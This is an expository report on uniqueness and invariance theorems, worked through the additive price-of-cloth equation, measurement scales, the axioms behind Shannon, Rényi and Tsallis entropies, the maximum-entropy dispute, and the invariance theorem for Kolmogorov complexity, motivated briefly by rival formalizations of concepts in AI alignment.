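# Uniqueness Theorems and Invariance Results as Signs of a Natural Concept

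## What does it mean for a definition to be unique up to a trivial choice?

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one thing, such as a definition, meets a given list of conditions. Information theorists measure the uncertainty in a message with a formula called entropy, and they can prove that any measure of uncertainty with a few reasonable-looking properties must be that formula, apart from the choice of unit. Economists have a comparable theorem for utility, the number that represents how strongly a person prefers one prospect to another. Such theorems are attractive when people disagree about what a word should mean, because they seem to settle the question. Researchers disagree in this way in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. They talk about goals, optimisation and corrigibility (an AI system's disposition to let its operators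 correct, change or shut it down), and for some of these words they have several rival formalizations, or mathematical definitions of an informal concept.

How much a theorem of this kind settles is easiest to see in a case small enough to prove in full.

### The price of cloth

Suppose a draper's price for a piece of cloth depends only on its length, so a piece of length x costs f(x). Suppose also that a piece of length x + y costs as much as separate pieces of lengths x and y, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all lengths x and y. If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in length never makes the price jump, then f(x) = cx for some constant c.

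The proof starts with whole numbers. Two pieces of length x cost 2f(x), three cost 3f(x), and in general f(nx) = nf(x). Setting x to 1/n of a metre gives f(1) = nf(1/n), so f(1/n) = f(1)/n, and m such pieces together cost f(m/n) = (m/n)f(1). Let c be f(1), the price of one metre. Then f(x) = cx for every length that is a fraction. The number √2 is not a fraction, but the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approach it. Their prices are c times each of them, so the prices approach c√2. Because f is continuous, the prices also approach f(√2), so f(√2) = c√2. The same argument works for any other length. Conversely, every choice of c gives a price rule that meets all the conditions.

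Every theorem of this kind involves a type of object, the axioms a definition must meet, and a choice that the theorem leaves free. In this case, the object is a function of length alone, the axioms are additivity and continuity, and the free choice is the constant c.

How much the axioms leave undetermined depends heavily on the type of object being defined. Suppose the price also depends on the width w of the cloth, and both axioms stay the same. The proof then applies separately to each width and gives f(x, w) = c(w)x, where c can be any function of width. The free choice is now a whole function rather than a single number.

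Without continuity, additivity alone no longer forces f(x) = cx. In 1905 Georg Hamel used the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that most mathematicians accept, to prove that infinitely many other functions satisfy the additivity equation. Nobody can write one of them down, and the graph of each comes arbitrarily close to every possible combination of length and price, so a draper who used one would have to pay customers enormous sums to take certain short pieces. Requiring that no price be negative rules these functions out, and additivity then forces f(x) = cx without continuity. The same formula can therefore follow from different sets of axioms, some easier to defend than others.

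### What "up to" covers

"Unique up to" means the same except for a stated kind of change. The draper's price rule is unique up to multiplication by a constant. Four kinds of change come up again and again:

- a change of unit, as when one multiplies inches by 2.54 to get centimetres;
- a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive number and then adds a constant, as in °F = °C × 9/5 + 32;
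- an added constant, as when two surveyors both work in metres but one counts height from sea level and the other from the valley floor;
- a relabelling, as when different people stand in the same queue.

Mathematicians call a relabelling an isomorphism. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes define a set A with a relation R as isomorphic to a set A′ with a relation R′ if the members of A can be paired one to one with those of A′ so that a stands in R to b exactly when their partners stand in R′. Sets of the same size need not be isomorphic. For example, three people who all know one another cannot be paired with three mutual strangers in a way that preserves who knows whom.

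These kinds are not entirely separate. Taking logarithms turns multiplying by 2.54 into adding log 2.54, so a free choice of unit for a quantity becomes a free additive constant for its logarithm.

An extra axiom can also remove a remaining choice. Luce and Suppes show this with probability. If probabilities only have to add for mutually exclusive events, the unit stays free, and the certain event X could have probability 50.1. Requiring independent events to satisfy P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) fixes the unit. On their definition of independence, the certain event is independent of itself, so P(X) = P(X)P(X), which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Since X is more probable than an impossible event, P(X) = 1.

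### Which statements survive the choice

Whether a remaining choice is trivial depends on what one wants to say with the quantity. The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked this out after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years, without reaching agreement, whether anyone can measure human sensation. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes sorting scales by the changes one can make to their numbers while the scale still serves its purpose. The loosest type, the nominal scale, uses numerals only as labels, as on football shirts, and matters less for definitions than the other types.

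| Scale | Permitted change | Example | Keeps its truth | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | "feldspar is harder than talc" | "the gap in hardness is the same" |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius, calendar dates | "this rise was three times that one" | "twice as hot" |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length, weight | "twice as long" | "its length is 3", with no unit |

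The rule behind the table is that a statement is meaningful on a scale if no permitted change can turn it from true to false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that a body at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6 rather than 2. Ratios of differences stay the same. The step from 30 to 60 °C is three times the step from 20 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 54 and 18 degrees, which is also three to one.

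On an ordinal scale, even comparisons of averages depend on the choice of numbers. The usual hardness numbers are 1 for talc, 4 for fluorite and 6 for feldspar. A piece of talc and a piece of feldspar average 3.5, less than the 4 of two pieces of fluorite. Squaring the numbers keeps the minerals in the same order, but the averages become 18.5 and 16, which reverses the comparison. Stevens admitted that psychologists who average ordinal scores often get fruitful results, and the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to his typology as a guide to data analysis. Their objection is mostly about which statistics a researcher should run. Even if they are right, a claim that changes with an arbitrary choice of numbers is not a claim about the minerals.

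Two definitions can both be "unique" even though their uniqueness theorems fix very different amounts. If a quantity is unique up to a choice of unit, it makes sense to say that one thing has twice as much of it as another, whereas a quantity that is unique only up to an increasing function gives only a ranking.

### Three families of result

The cloth theorem is an axiomatic characterization. One fixes the type of object, states axioms about the definition itself, and proves that only one formula satisfies them, up to a remaining choice. The theorem for entropy is another example.

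An invariance theorem takes an existing definition that contains an arbitrary choice and bounds how much the result can change when that choice changes. For example, the number of digits needed to write a whole number depends on the base, but moving from base ten to base two multiplies the count by about 3.32, give or take at most four digits, however large the number is. For Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, the arbitrary choice is the programming language. Such a theorem shows that a definition depends less on the arbitrary choice than it appears to, but it does not rule out rival definitions.

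The axioms of a representation theorem describe things or choices in the world without using numbers, and the conclusion is that numbers of a certain kind can represent them. For example, we can compare rods by laying them side by side and combine them by laying them end to end. The axioms are that the order of joining makes no difference; that adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison does not change the result; that two copies of a rod are longer than one; that enough copies of a short rod will match any long one; and that whenever one rod is longer than another, some rod is small enough to fit in the gap. These axioms imply that there is a function f such that f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when rod a is at least as long as rod b, and f(a joined to b) = f(a) + f(b). Utility is the famous example in economics, with a person's choices in place of the rods.

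Luce and Suppes separate the question of whether a numerical representation exists from the question of how far it is unique. They give a short proof of uniqueness for the simplest case, a set of objects that all balance one another on a pair of scales. Let f and f* be two additive ways of assigning weights, and let a be any one of the objects. A collection of n objects weighs nf(a) under f and nf*(a) under f*. The ratio of these weights is f(a)/f*(a) for every n, so the two assignments differ only in their unit.

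This uniqueness holds within a chosen form of representation, here an additive one, but it doesn't help us choose the form. We could instead require numbers that multiply when two rods are joined, and the function e^f would represent the rods just as faithfully. Luce and Suppes give the real example of speed in special relativity, where speeds do not simply add but a certain transformation of them does. Both the ordinary measure and the transformed one are unique up to a unit.

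### Lists with one solution, many or none

A list of axioms may be satisfied by many definitions, exactly one, or none. If we require only that the price of cloth vary continuously with length, infinitely many pricing rules qualify, with or without bulk discounts. If we also require additivity and fix the price of one metre at five euros, exactly one rule remains. Additivity and a minimum charge of one euro for any piece, however short, can each be satisfied alone but not together. A metre consists of n pieces of length 1/n, each costing at least one euro, so the metre would have to cost at least n euros for every n, which is impossible.

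A list of axioms can also have exactly the right solutions and still be uninformative. Suppose the only axiom is that x metres cost x times as much as one metre. Only the rules f(x) = cx satisfy it, so this is a valid uniqueness theorem that leaves the same choice of c as before, but it is worthless because the axiom just restates the formula.

It is hard to say how the good theorem differs, because additivity and continuity together are also logically equivalent to f(x) = cx. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about economics. If 78% of the people in a data set behave as if they maximise a utility function, then exactly 78% satisfy any equivalent set of axioms, so restating the theory as axioms cannot improve its fit. Such theorems would be useless to someone who saw every logical consequence at once. For everyone else, Gilboa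 and colleagues argue, their value lies in persuasion, through reasoning that people would accept and use themselves. Someone may find the idea of maximising a function bizarre and still agree that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she should prefer tea to water.

On that account, we should ask whether anyone could have a reason to accept each axiom that is not already a reason to accept the formula. Additivity does well on this test, because a customer who has never thought about a price per metre can still compare the cost of buying two pieces separately with the cost of buying them together. Most doubtful cases have several plausible axioms and one whose main recommendation is that the favoured formula satisfies it.

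### Natural concepts

In this report, a concept is natural if its boundaries come from its subject matter and not from the definer's choices, so that independent approaches reach the same definition. Philosophers of measurement have long disputed whether quantities are natural in this sense. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so that length by ruler and length by light pulse are strictly two concepts. Ernst Mach had earlier made a related point about temperature. Thermometer fluids expand at different rates, and the rates are not proportional to one another, so two thermometers that agree at freezing and at boiling can disagree in between. Mach held that there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until somebody chose a standard.

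According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists reply that different procedures often give similar results because they respond to the same facts. I think thermodynamics gives the realists some support, because its temperature scale doesn't depend on any particular fluid.

A uniqueness theorem guarantees that everyone who accepts its axioms will arrive at the same formula. That may seem even stronger evidence than agreement among thermometers, but each thermometer has been in contact with the world, whereas people who agree on a formula may only have started from the same axioms, which were themselves written by people. The draper's theorem is correct, but many shops don't follow its formula, because they give a discount on a whole roll. It is therefore unclear whether having such a theorem shows that a formalization has found its concept.

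## How do the Shannon–Khinchin axioms force the entropy formula, and what if one is weakened?

Entropy is a good case on which to test that doubt, because it has a famous uniqueness theorem and also a practical justification that does not use the theorem. The American engineer Claude Shannon wanted a number for how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probability of each possibility. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) he proposed that such a measure, which he called H, should have three properties:

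- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities changes H only a little.
- Growth: when all outcomes are equally likely, H rises with the number of outcomes.
- The chain rule: if a choice takes place in two stages, its H is the H of the first stage plus the average H of the second, where each possible second stage counts in proportion to its probability.

Shannon proved that the only functions with these properties are

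H = −K (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities and K is a positive constant. He called the quantity entropy because physicists already used a formula of that form, under that name, in statistical mechanics. If K is 1 and the logarithms have base 2, the unit is the bit, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit.

Shannon illustrated the chain rule with three outcomes, A, B and C, of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One way to produce them is to toss a fair coin, take A on heads, and on tails choose between B and C with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The coin contributes one bit. The second choice has an entropy of 0.918 bits but happens only half the time, so the total is 1 + 1/2 × 0.918 = 1.459 bits. Another way is to start by deciding whether the outcome is C and, if it isn't, choose between A and B with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. The total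 is then 0.650 + 5/6 × 0.971, which is again 1.459 bits.

This agreement is the best reason to accept the chain rule. Someone who learns a result in stages ends up knowing exactly what she would have known had she learned it all at once, so the order of the stages should not affect how much uncertainty she has lost. This reason doesn't involve logarithms, so it supports the rule independently of the formula. But it supports only part of the rule, because it doesn't explain why the second stage should have a weight of 1/2 rather than, say, the square of 1/2. The main rivals of Shannon's entropy differ from it in this weight.

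Textbooks usually give a slightly different list, which they credit jointly to Shannon and to the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, who reworked the mathematical foundations of the theory in the early 1950s. Korbel (2026), in the review *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, gives four axioms. Two of them, continuity and the chain rule, are the same as before. The third is maximality, which replaces growth and means that, for a fixed number of outcomes, uncertainty is greatest when they are all equally likely. The fourth is expandability, which is new and means that adding an impossible outcome changes nothing. Together, maximality and expandability imply a weak form of growth, because five equally likely outcomes are as uncertain as the same five plus an impossible sixth, and that can't be more uncertain than six equally likely outcomes.

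### From the axioms to the formula

The proof begins with φ(n), the uncertainty of n equally likely outcomes. To pick one of six outcomes, we can pick one of two groups and then one of the three members of that group, so the chain rule gives φ(6) = φ(2) + φ(3). In the same way, φ(nm) = φ(n) + φ(m) for any whole numbers n and m, so φ(nᵏ) = kφ(n).

The logarithm behaves like this, but so do other functions, such as the number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 4 = 2 × 2 and 6 = 2 × 3 have two each, and their product, 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, has four. Uncertainty must grow with the number of outcomes, which rules this function out, because 4 has two prime factors and 5 has only one.

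Growth in fact leaves only the logarithm. Consider φ(3) and φ(2). The tenth power of 3 is 59,049, which lies between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Because φ never falls as n rises, 10φ(3) lies between 15φ(2) and 16φ(2), so φ(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times φ(2). The hundredth power of 3 lies between 2¹⁵⁸ and 2¹⁵⁹, which narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59, and higher powers narrow it as far as we like. The logarithm obeys the same inequalities, so φ(3)/φ(2) must equal log 3/log 2, which is about 1.585. The argument works for any other pair of numbers, and therefore φ(n) = K log n. (If φ(2) is zero, K is zero too. Khinchin's list, unlike Shannon's, technically allows a measure that gives zero to everything.)

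Probabilities that are fractions come next. Take six equally likely tickets, and mark three of them A, two B and one C. Drawing a ticket has an uncertainty of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. We can also learn the letter first and then learn which of the tickets with that letter it was. The chain rule gives

2.585 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + 1/2 × log₂ 3 + 1/3 × log₂ 2 + 1/6 × log₂ 1.

The last three terms add up to 1.126, which leaves 1.459 bits for the letter. With k tickets, of which kᵢ carry the i-th letter, the same step gives log k = H + Σ (kᵢ/k) log kᵢ. Since the shares kᵢ/k add up to 1, this rearranges to H = −Σ (kᵢ/k) log (kᵢ/k), which is Shannon's formula.

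Continuity extends the formula to irrational probabilities, as it did for the piece of cloth √2 metres long. Any list of probabilities is a limit of lists of fractions, and H is continuous, so the formula must hold for every list.

The axioms leave only the constant K free. Shannon notes that K amounts to a choice of unit, and changing the base of the logarithm has the same effect. With natural logarithms, the three outcomes have an entropy of 1.011 instead of 1.459. Entropy is therefore measured on a ratio scale, like length.

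### Which axiom does most of the work?

Many different functions satisfy continuity, maximality and expandability. One is the chance of losing a bet on the most likely outcome. This is 1 minus the largest probability, which changes continuously, is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and does not change when impossible outcomes are added. For A, B and C it is 1/2, but the chain rule would require 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.667, since the bettor loses the coin toss half the time and the choice between B and C a third of the time. Another is the chance that two independent draws give different outcomes, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which also satisfies these three axioms and breaks the chain rule. Korbel accordingly describes the three as basic regularity conditions and gives the key role to the chain rule.

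D. K. Faddeev showed in 1956 that the proof does not need growth, maximality or expandability. *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) states his theorem for measures that are never negative. The theorem's conditions are continuity, indifference to the order of the outcomes, and a simple case of the chain rule in which one outcome splits into two. Leinster (2017), in *Functional Equations II*, a post about a course he was teaching, points out that the condition about order is also unnecessary if one assumes the full chain rule. He had thought it almost unthinkable to leave that condition out of the axioms for a measure of uncertainty.

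If we don't assume that φ(n) grows with n, continuity rules out the count of prime factors instead. To choose among n + 1 equally likely outcomes, we can first decide whether the result is the last one and, if not, choose among the other n. When n is large, the first step almost certainly rules out the last outcome, so its uncertainty is close to zero, and it follows that the difference between φ(n + 1) and φ(n) tends to zero. The number of prime factors keeps jumping from one integer to the next, so it fails this condition. Leinster remarks that this case of equal probabilities is the only hard part of Faddeev's theorem.

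Baez and colleagues then changed the subject of the axioms. They assign a number to a process that turns one outcome into another, and they call that number the information loss. The process is deterministic and may merge outcomes, as when someone rolls a die and reports only whether the number was odd or even. They assume that

- the loss in two successive processes is the sum of the two losses;
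- if a coin with probability λ of heads decides which of two processes to run, the loss is λ times the loss in one plus 1 − λ times the loss in the other;
- a slight change in the process changes the loss only slightly.

Any such measure of loss must be a constant times H before the process minus H after it. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, reporting B and C alike as "not A" changes the distribution to (1/2, 1/2) and loses 0.459 bits. If we then stop reporting anything, we lose the remaining bit. The entropy of a distribution is thus the loss when a process merges all its outcomes into one. Merging a certain outcome with an impossible one loses nothing, because we still know which of them occurred.

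None of these conditions suggests p log p, which Baez and colleagues regard as the charm of the result. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a later and longer treatment, also counts the simplicity of the axioms as the advantage of moving from distributions to processes. But the result isn't really an independent theorem about entropy, because its proof defines entropy as the loss when all outcomes merge, shows that this entropy satisfies Faddeev's conditions, and applies his theorem. The weights λ and 1 − λ are the chain rule's weights in another form.

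The result also depends on the process being deterministic. *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) proves that the only non-negative measure of loss that extends the result to processes that may add randomness is the one that is always zero. If a process starts with an outcome that is certain, randomises it into A, B or C, and then merges those three back into one, it changes nothing overall, so its total loss is zero. Losses add and are never negative, so each stage must have zero loss, including the merging stage, whose loss was supposed to be the entropy.

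### Shannon's own reason for the formula

Shannon wrote that the uniqueness theorem and its assumptions were "in no way necessary for the present theory", and that he gave the theorem mainly to make his later definitions plausible. The real justification of the definitions, he wrote, would lie in their implications. The most important of these is the source coding theorem, which is about how far one can compress a message.

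Suppose a machine prints the letters A, B and C independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and we want to store its output in binary digits from which we can recover every letter. Writing A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11 takes 1.5 digits per letter on average. If we instead give each of the nine possible pairs of letters its own codeword, the best code needs an average of about 1.486 digits per letter.

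To see how far this can go, take a message of 600 letters. It will contain roughly 300 As, 200 Bs and 100 Cs, and any particular message with those numbers has probability

(1/2)³⁰⁰ × (1/3)²⁰⁰ × (1/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁸⁷⁵.

Nearly all the probability lies with messages roughly like this one, so there must be about 2⁸⁷⁵ of them. There are 2⁸⁷⁵ strings of 875 binary digits, so about 875 digits are enough to give each likely message its own string. That is 1.459 digits per letter, which is the entropy. We can't save much more, because each digit we drop halves the number of strings. For a sufficiently long message, a code that uses even 1% fewer digits leaves almost all the likely messages without a string.

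The source coding theorem makes this precise. No code that lets one recover every message uses fewer than H binary digits per letter on average, and codes for long enough blocks come as close to H as one likes. Shannon also removed a possible vagueness in the word "likely". If one ranks all messages of N letters from most to least probable and counts how many it takes to reach a total probability of q, the logarithm of that count, divided by N, approaches H as N grows. This holds for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so in the long run it doesn't matter whether one covers half of the probability or 99.99% of it.

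The argument gives entropy an operational meaning, because H equals the best achievable performance in a task, here storing letters in as few binary digits as possible. It also leads to p log p by a different route. A letter of probability p appears about pN times in a long message of N letters, and each appearance multiplies the probability of the message by p. The argument assumes nothing about how uncertainty should combine, so the minimum of 1.459 digits per letter holds even for someone who rejects the chain rule. The theorem also fixes the unit of entropy as the binary digit.

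This support applies only to the task the theorem covers, which is encoding long messages with stable statistics so that they can be recovered exactly, using as few digits as possible on average. Someone who cares strongly about avoiding an occasional very long string would need to minimise something else. An ecologist measuring a forest's diversity may have no message to compress.

### Two rivals with their own theorems

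People have proposed other entropies for such purposes. Two of them, Rényi's and Tsallis's, come from changing only the chain rule. Each is a family of formulas with an adjustable number q, called its order.

For any positive q other than 1, the Tsallis entropy of order q is (1 − Σ pᵢ^q)/(q − 1). It approaches Shannon's entropy in natural logarithms as q approaches 1. It is named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, who wrote about it in 1988. Baez and colleagues point out that Havrda and Charvát had published a similar formula in 1967, and that Patil and Taillie had used the same formula as Tsallis in 1982 to measure biological diversity.

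At order 2 the formula becomes 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two independent draws differ. For A, B and C it is 1 − (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36) = 0.611. For the fair coin it is 0.5, and for the choice between B and C it is 0.444. The ordinary chain rule would give 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.444 = 0.722 instead of 0.611. Squaring the weight 1/2 gives the correct value, 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.444 = 0.611.

The probability of reaching the second stage is squared because two draws both have to reach it. The draws differ in the coin toss half the time. The only other way they can differ is if both coins come up tails, which has probability 1/4, and the later choices between B and C differ, which then has probability 4/9.

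Baez and colleagues show that if one makes this change, weighting the two processes by λ^q and (1 − λ)^q instead of λ and 1 − λ, and keeps their other two axioms, the only possible measure of loss is a constant times the difference in Tsallis entropy of order q. The proof is the same as before, except that it uses a theorem by Furuichi instead of Faddeev's.

Korbel gives another version, which keeps continuity, maximality and expandability. It averages the second-stage entropies, weighting them by the first-stage probabilities raised to the power q and rescaled to add up to 1. The joint entropy is then the first-stage entropy plus this average plus (1 − q) times their product. In our example the average is 0.222, and 0.5 + 0.222 − 0.5 × 0.222 is again 0.611. When q isn't 1, the product term fixes the scale of the entropy, much as the rule for independent events fixed the scale of probability.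 If we doubled every Tsallis entropy in our example, the left side of the equation would become 1.222 and the right side 1.0.

The Rényi entropy of order q is log(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1 − q). At order 2 it is −log₂ 0.389 = 1.363 bits for A, B and C. Unlike Tsallis entropy, it adds up for independent events, so two fair coins have 2 bits. It differs from Shannon's rule only in how it averages the second stage.

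At order 2, we turn each second-stage entropy x into 2⁻ˣ, average the results with the rescaled squares as weights, and turn the average back into bits. After heads no choice remains, so x is 0 and 2⁻ˣ is 1. After tails x is 0.848 bits and 2⁻ˣ is 5/9. The average of 1 and 5/9 is 7/9, which turns back into 0.363 bits, and adding the coin's one bit gives 1.363. Korbel reports that, for each order, the first three Khinchin axioms and a chain rule of this type lead to Rényi entropy.

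| | Formula | A, B and C | One fair coin, then two | How the second stage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.459 | 1, then 2 | average weighted by p |
| Rényi, order 2 | −log₂ Σ p² | 1.363 | 1, then 2 | average of 2⁻ˣ, weighted by rescaled p² |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 1 − Σ p² | 0.611 | 0.5, then 0.75 | sum weighted by p² |

These are different measures of uncertainty, not one measure in different units. Compare a fair coin with a lottery whose four outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The lottery is more uncertain by Shannon's entropy, at 1.357 bits against 1 for the coin. The coin is more uncertain by either of the others at order 2, because two draws differ 50% of the time for the coin and 48% for the lottery. Orders above 1 give more weight to common outcomes, and orders below 1 give more weight to rare ones.

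Some of the rival axioms are more convincing than others. At order 2, the weights for Tsallis entropy are justified because the quantity is about two draws. That justification doesn't extend to order 1.7, where it's hard to see why anyone would choose the weights unless they already wanted the formula. The averaging rule for Rényi entropy is even harder to motivate directly. Jakšić (2018), in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I*, calls the axiomatic characterizations of Shannon's entropy intuitive and beautiful and those of Rényi's "perhaps less natural". He instead introduces Rényi entropy through large deviations, the study of how quickly the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the number of trials grows.

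### The dispute over maximum entropy

In statistics, the choice of entropy can change the conclusions drawn from data. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, under which someone with partial information about a system should adopt the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the information. The aim is to assume as little as possible beyond the evidence. If the entropy is Shannon's and the only information is the average energy, the principle yields the standard distribution of statistical physics.

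In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to prove that this method is the only consistent one. Their axioms describe the conclusions of an inference and don't mention uncertainty. They require the result to be unique and not to depend on how one labels the states. Treating separate subsets of the states together or apart should give the same result, and so should treating independent systems together or apart. With no information, the result should be the uniform distribution. Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon's entropy meets these conditions.

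The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink examined the claim in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) and found that the axioms allow much more. Jizba and Korbel rebuilt his argument in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018). They conclude that a method satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximises (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)) for some positive q, or any increasing function of that quantity.

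The theorem thus leaves the order q free, with q = 1 giving Shannon's entropy. It also fixes entropy only up to an increasing function, because maximising a quantity uses only its ranking of the distributions. So in this setting entropy has only an ordinal scale, like the hardness of minerals. For a given q, Rényi and Tsallis entropy are increasing functions of each other, so maximising either under the same constraints gives the same result.

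The disagreement between this result and Shore and Johnson's comes from the axiom about independent systems. Suppose that two light switches are in different houses, that each is on 70% of the time, and that we know nothing else. These are the distributions with the greatest Shannon entropy and with the greatest entropy of order 2:

| | Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off |
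|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Order 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Each switch on its own is on 70% of the time under both methods. If the axiom only requires joint and separate treatment to agree about each system by itself, both methods satisfy it. If it also requires the joint probabilities to be products, such as 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, only Shannon's entropy does. Shore and Johnson used the product in their proof. Jizba and Korbel argue that this goes beyond the axiom as Shore and Johnson stated it, and that singling out Shannon's entropy requires a further condition, strong system independence. They write that having no information about an interaction between two systems is different from knowing that the systems are uncorrelated.

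The physicist Steve Pressé and his collaborators disagreed. According to Korbel, they argued that entropies that are not additive for independent systems introduce biases that the data do not warrant. Tsallis replied that their reading of the axioms may not suit strongly correlated systems, and Pressé's group defended it.

The switch example seems to support Pressé. Under order 2, learning that one switch is off raises the probability that the other is on from 0.70 to 0.83, although we have no reason to connect the two houses. Jizba and Korbel are right that the data don't prove the switches independent. But any method has to settle on one joint distribution, and they give no general reason to prefer a slight negative correlation to none. Their defence amounts to saying that q carries information about the system. For weak correlations, they derive a formula that relates how far q is from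 1 to how strong the correlations are. Someone who has such information can use it, but we have none about the switches.

Their main example comes from quantum physics. Two particles are entangled if no mixture of separately prepared particles could reproduce their correlations. Suppose we know only the average value b of a certain joint measurement on a pair of particles, on a scale from −1 to 1. If b is above about 0.414, maximising Shannon's entropy implies that the particles are entangled. But up to b = 0.5, an unentangled state fits the same data, so the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. At order 2 or above, the problem goes away. The false inference is a difficulty for the claim that Shannon's entropy always assumes the least. It doesn't bear directly on the disputed axiom, however, because the measurement is made jointly on both particles, whereas the axiom concerns separate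 information about separate systems. Jizba and Korbel themselves trace the false entanglement to the joint measurement.

*When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) looks for a version of the Shannon–Khinchin axioms that leads to Uffink's whole family. Korbel's review reports that a chain rule with generalised multiplication leads to this family. Requirements on a measure of uncertainty and requirements on inference can therefore lead to the same family of entropies, as Shore and Johnson had hoped, but the family has many members.

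Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, propose an extra axiom to narrow down Uffink's class of entropies. They argue that a uniform distribution is completely uninformative, so its entropy should not depend on the order q. Tsallis entropy violates this axiom. For six equally likely outcomes, it is 1.792 at order 1, 0.833 at order 2 and 0.486 at order 3. Rényi entropy satisfies the axiom, because it is log 6 (1.792 in natural units) at every order. The only family in Uffink's class that includes Shannon's entropy and satisfies the axiom is Rényi's.

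This result depends heavily on the requirement that the family include Shannon's entropy. Uffink's quantity, (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), also satisfies the new axiom, since it equals 6 for six equally likely outcomes at every order q. It is excluded only because Shannon's entropy gives log 6 for those outcomes. The logarithm therefore comes from Shannon's scale, not from the idea that uniform distributions are uninformative. The axiom also doesn't select a value of q. Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose estimating q from data by maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the observations most probable.

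Their axiom removes a real inconsistency, since someone who compared Tsallis entropies across different orders could rank the models differently from maximum likelihood. It does not affect the many successful fits of the distributions that maximise Tsallis entropy, because maximising Rényi entropy of the same order gives the same distributions. Under the axiom, the maximised log-likelihood always equals minus the Shannon entropy, even when the distribution came from maximising a different entropy.

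In his June 2026 review, Korbel sides with the broader reading of Shore and Johnson, which he had already defended in co-authored papers. He accepts the product rule when independence is part of the supplied information, but not when it is inferred merely because the information about each system is separate. He also warns that we can't identify the right entropy from an observed distribution. The heavy-tailed distributions that people associate with Tsallis entropy also result from maximising Rényi entropy, or from maximising Shannon entropy under a different constraint.

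For a physical system, Korbel starts from the number of possible arrangements. Five dice showing 4, 2, 6, 2 and 5 could show the same numbers in 60 different orders. As the number of independent parts in a system grows, the logarithm of the number of orders, divided by the number of parts, approaches Shannon's entropy. If the parts can join into larger structures, or if what happens next depends on the system's history, the number of arrangements can follow a different formula, and its logarithm then gives a different entropy. A physicist who can count the arrangements therefore has a reason, independent of any axioms, to choose one entropy over another, as Shannon did for messages.

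## What does the invariance theorem settle about Kolmogorov complexity?

Entropy describes a source of messages, and Shannon's formula for it requires the probability of every outcome. We can't apply the formula when all we have is a single string of a million binary digits. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single string without probabilities. It is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a million times. The first million binary digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can calculate them.

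Most strings have no such program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than n bits, so at least one string of every length has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program for it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full.

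This counting works in every programming language, but the complexity of a particular string seems to depend heavily on the language. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme example. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. We can turn any ordinary language into a new one in which the program 0 prints s, and a program that begins with 1 runs the rest as a program in the ordinary language. The new language can do everything the ordinary one can, but s now has a complexity of 1.

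### An interpreter in front of the program

Call a language universal if, for every other language, it has an interpreter: a string q that we can put in front of any program p of the other language so that the two together do exactly what p does. Write C_U(x) for the complexity of the string x in language U. According to the invariance theorem, if U is universal and V is any language at all, there is a constant c such that

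C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + c for every string x.

To prove it, let p be the shortest program for x in V, and let q be an interpreter for V written in U. Then q followed by p is a program for x in U, so the shortest program for x in U is no longer than q and p together. Since q doesn't depend on x, its length serves as c for every string. If V is also universal, the same argument with U and V exchanged gives a bound in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter.

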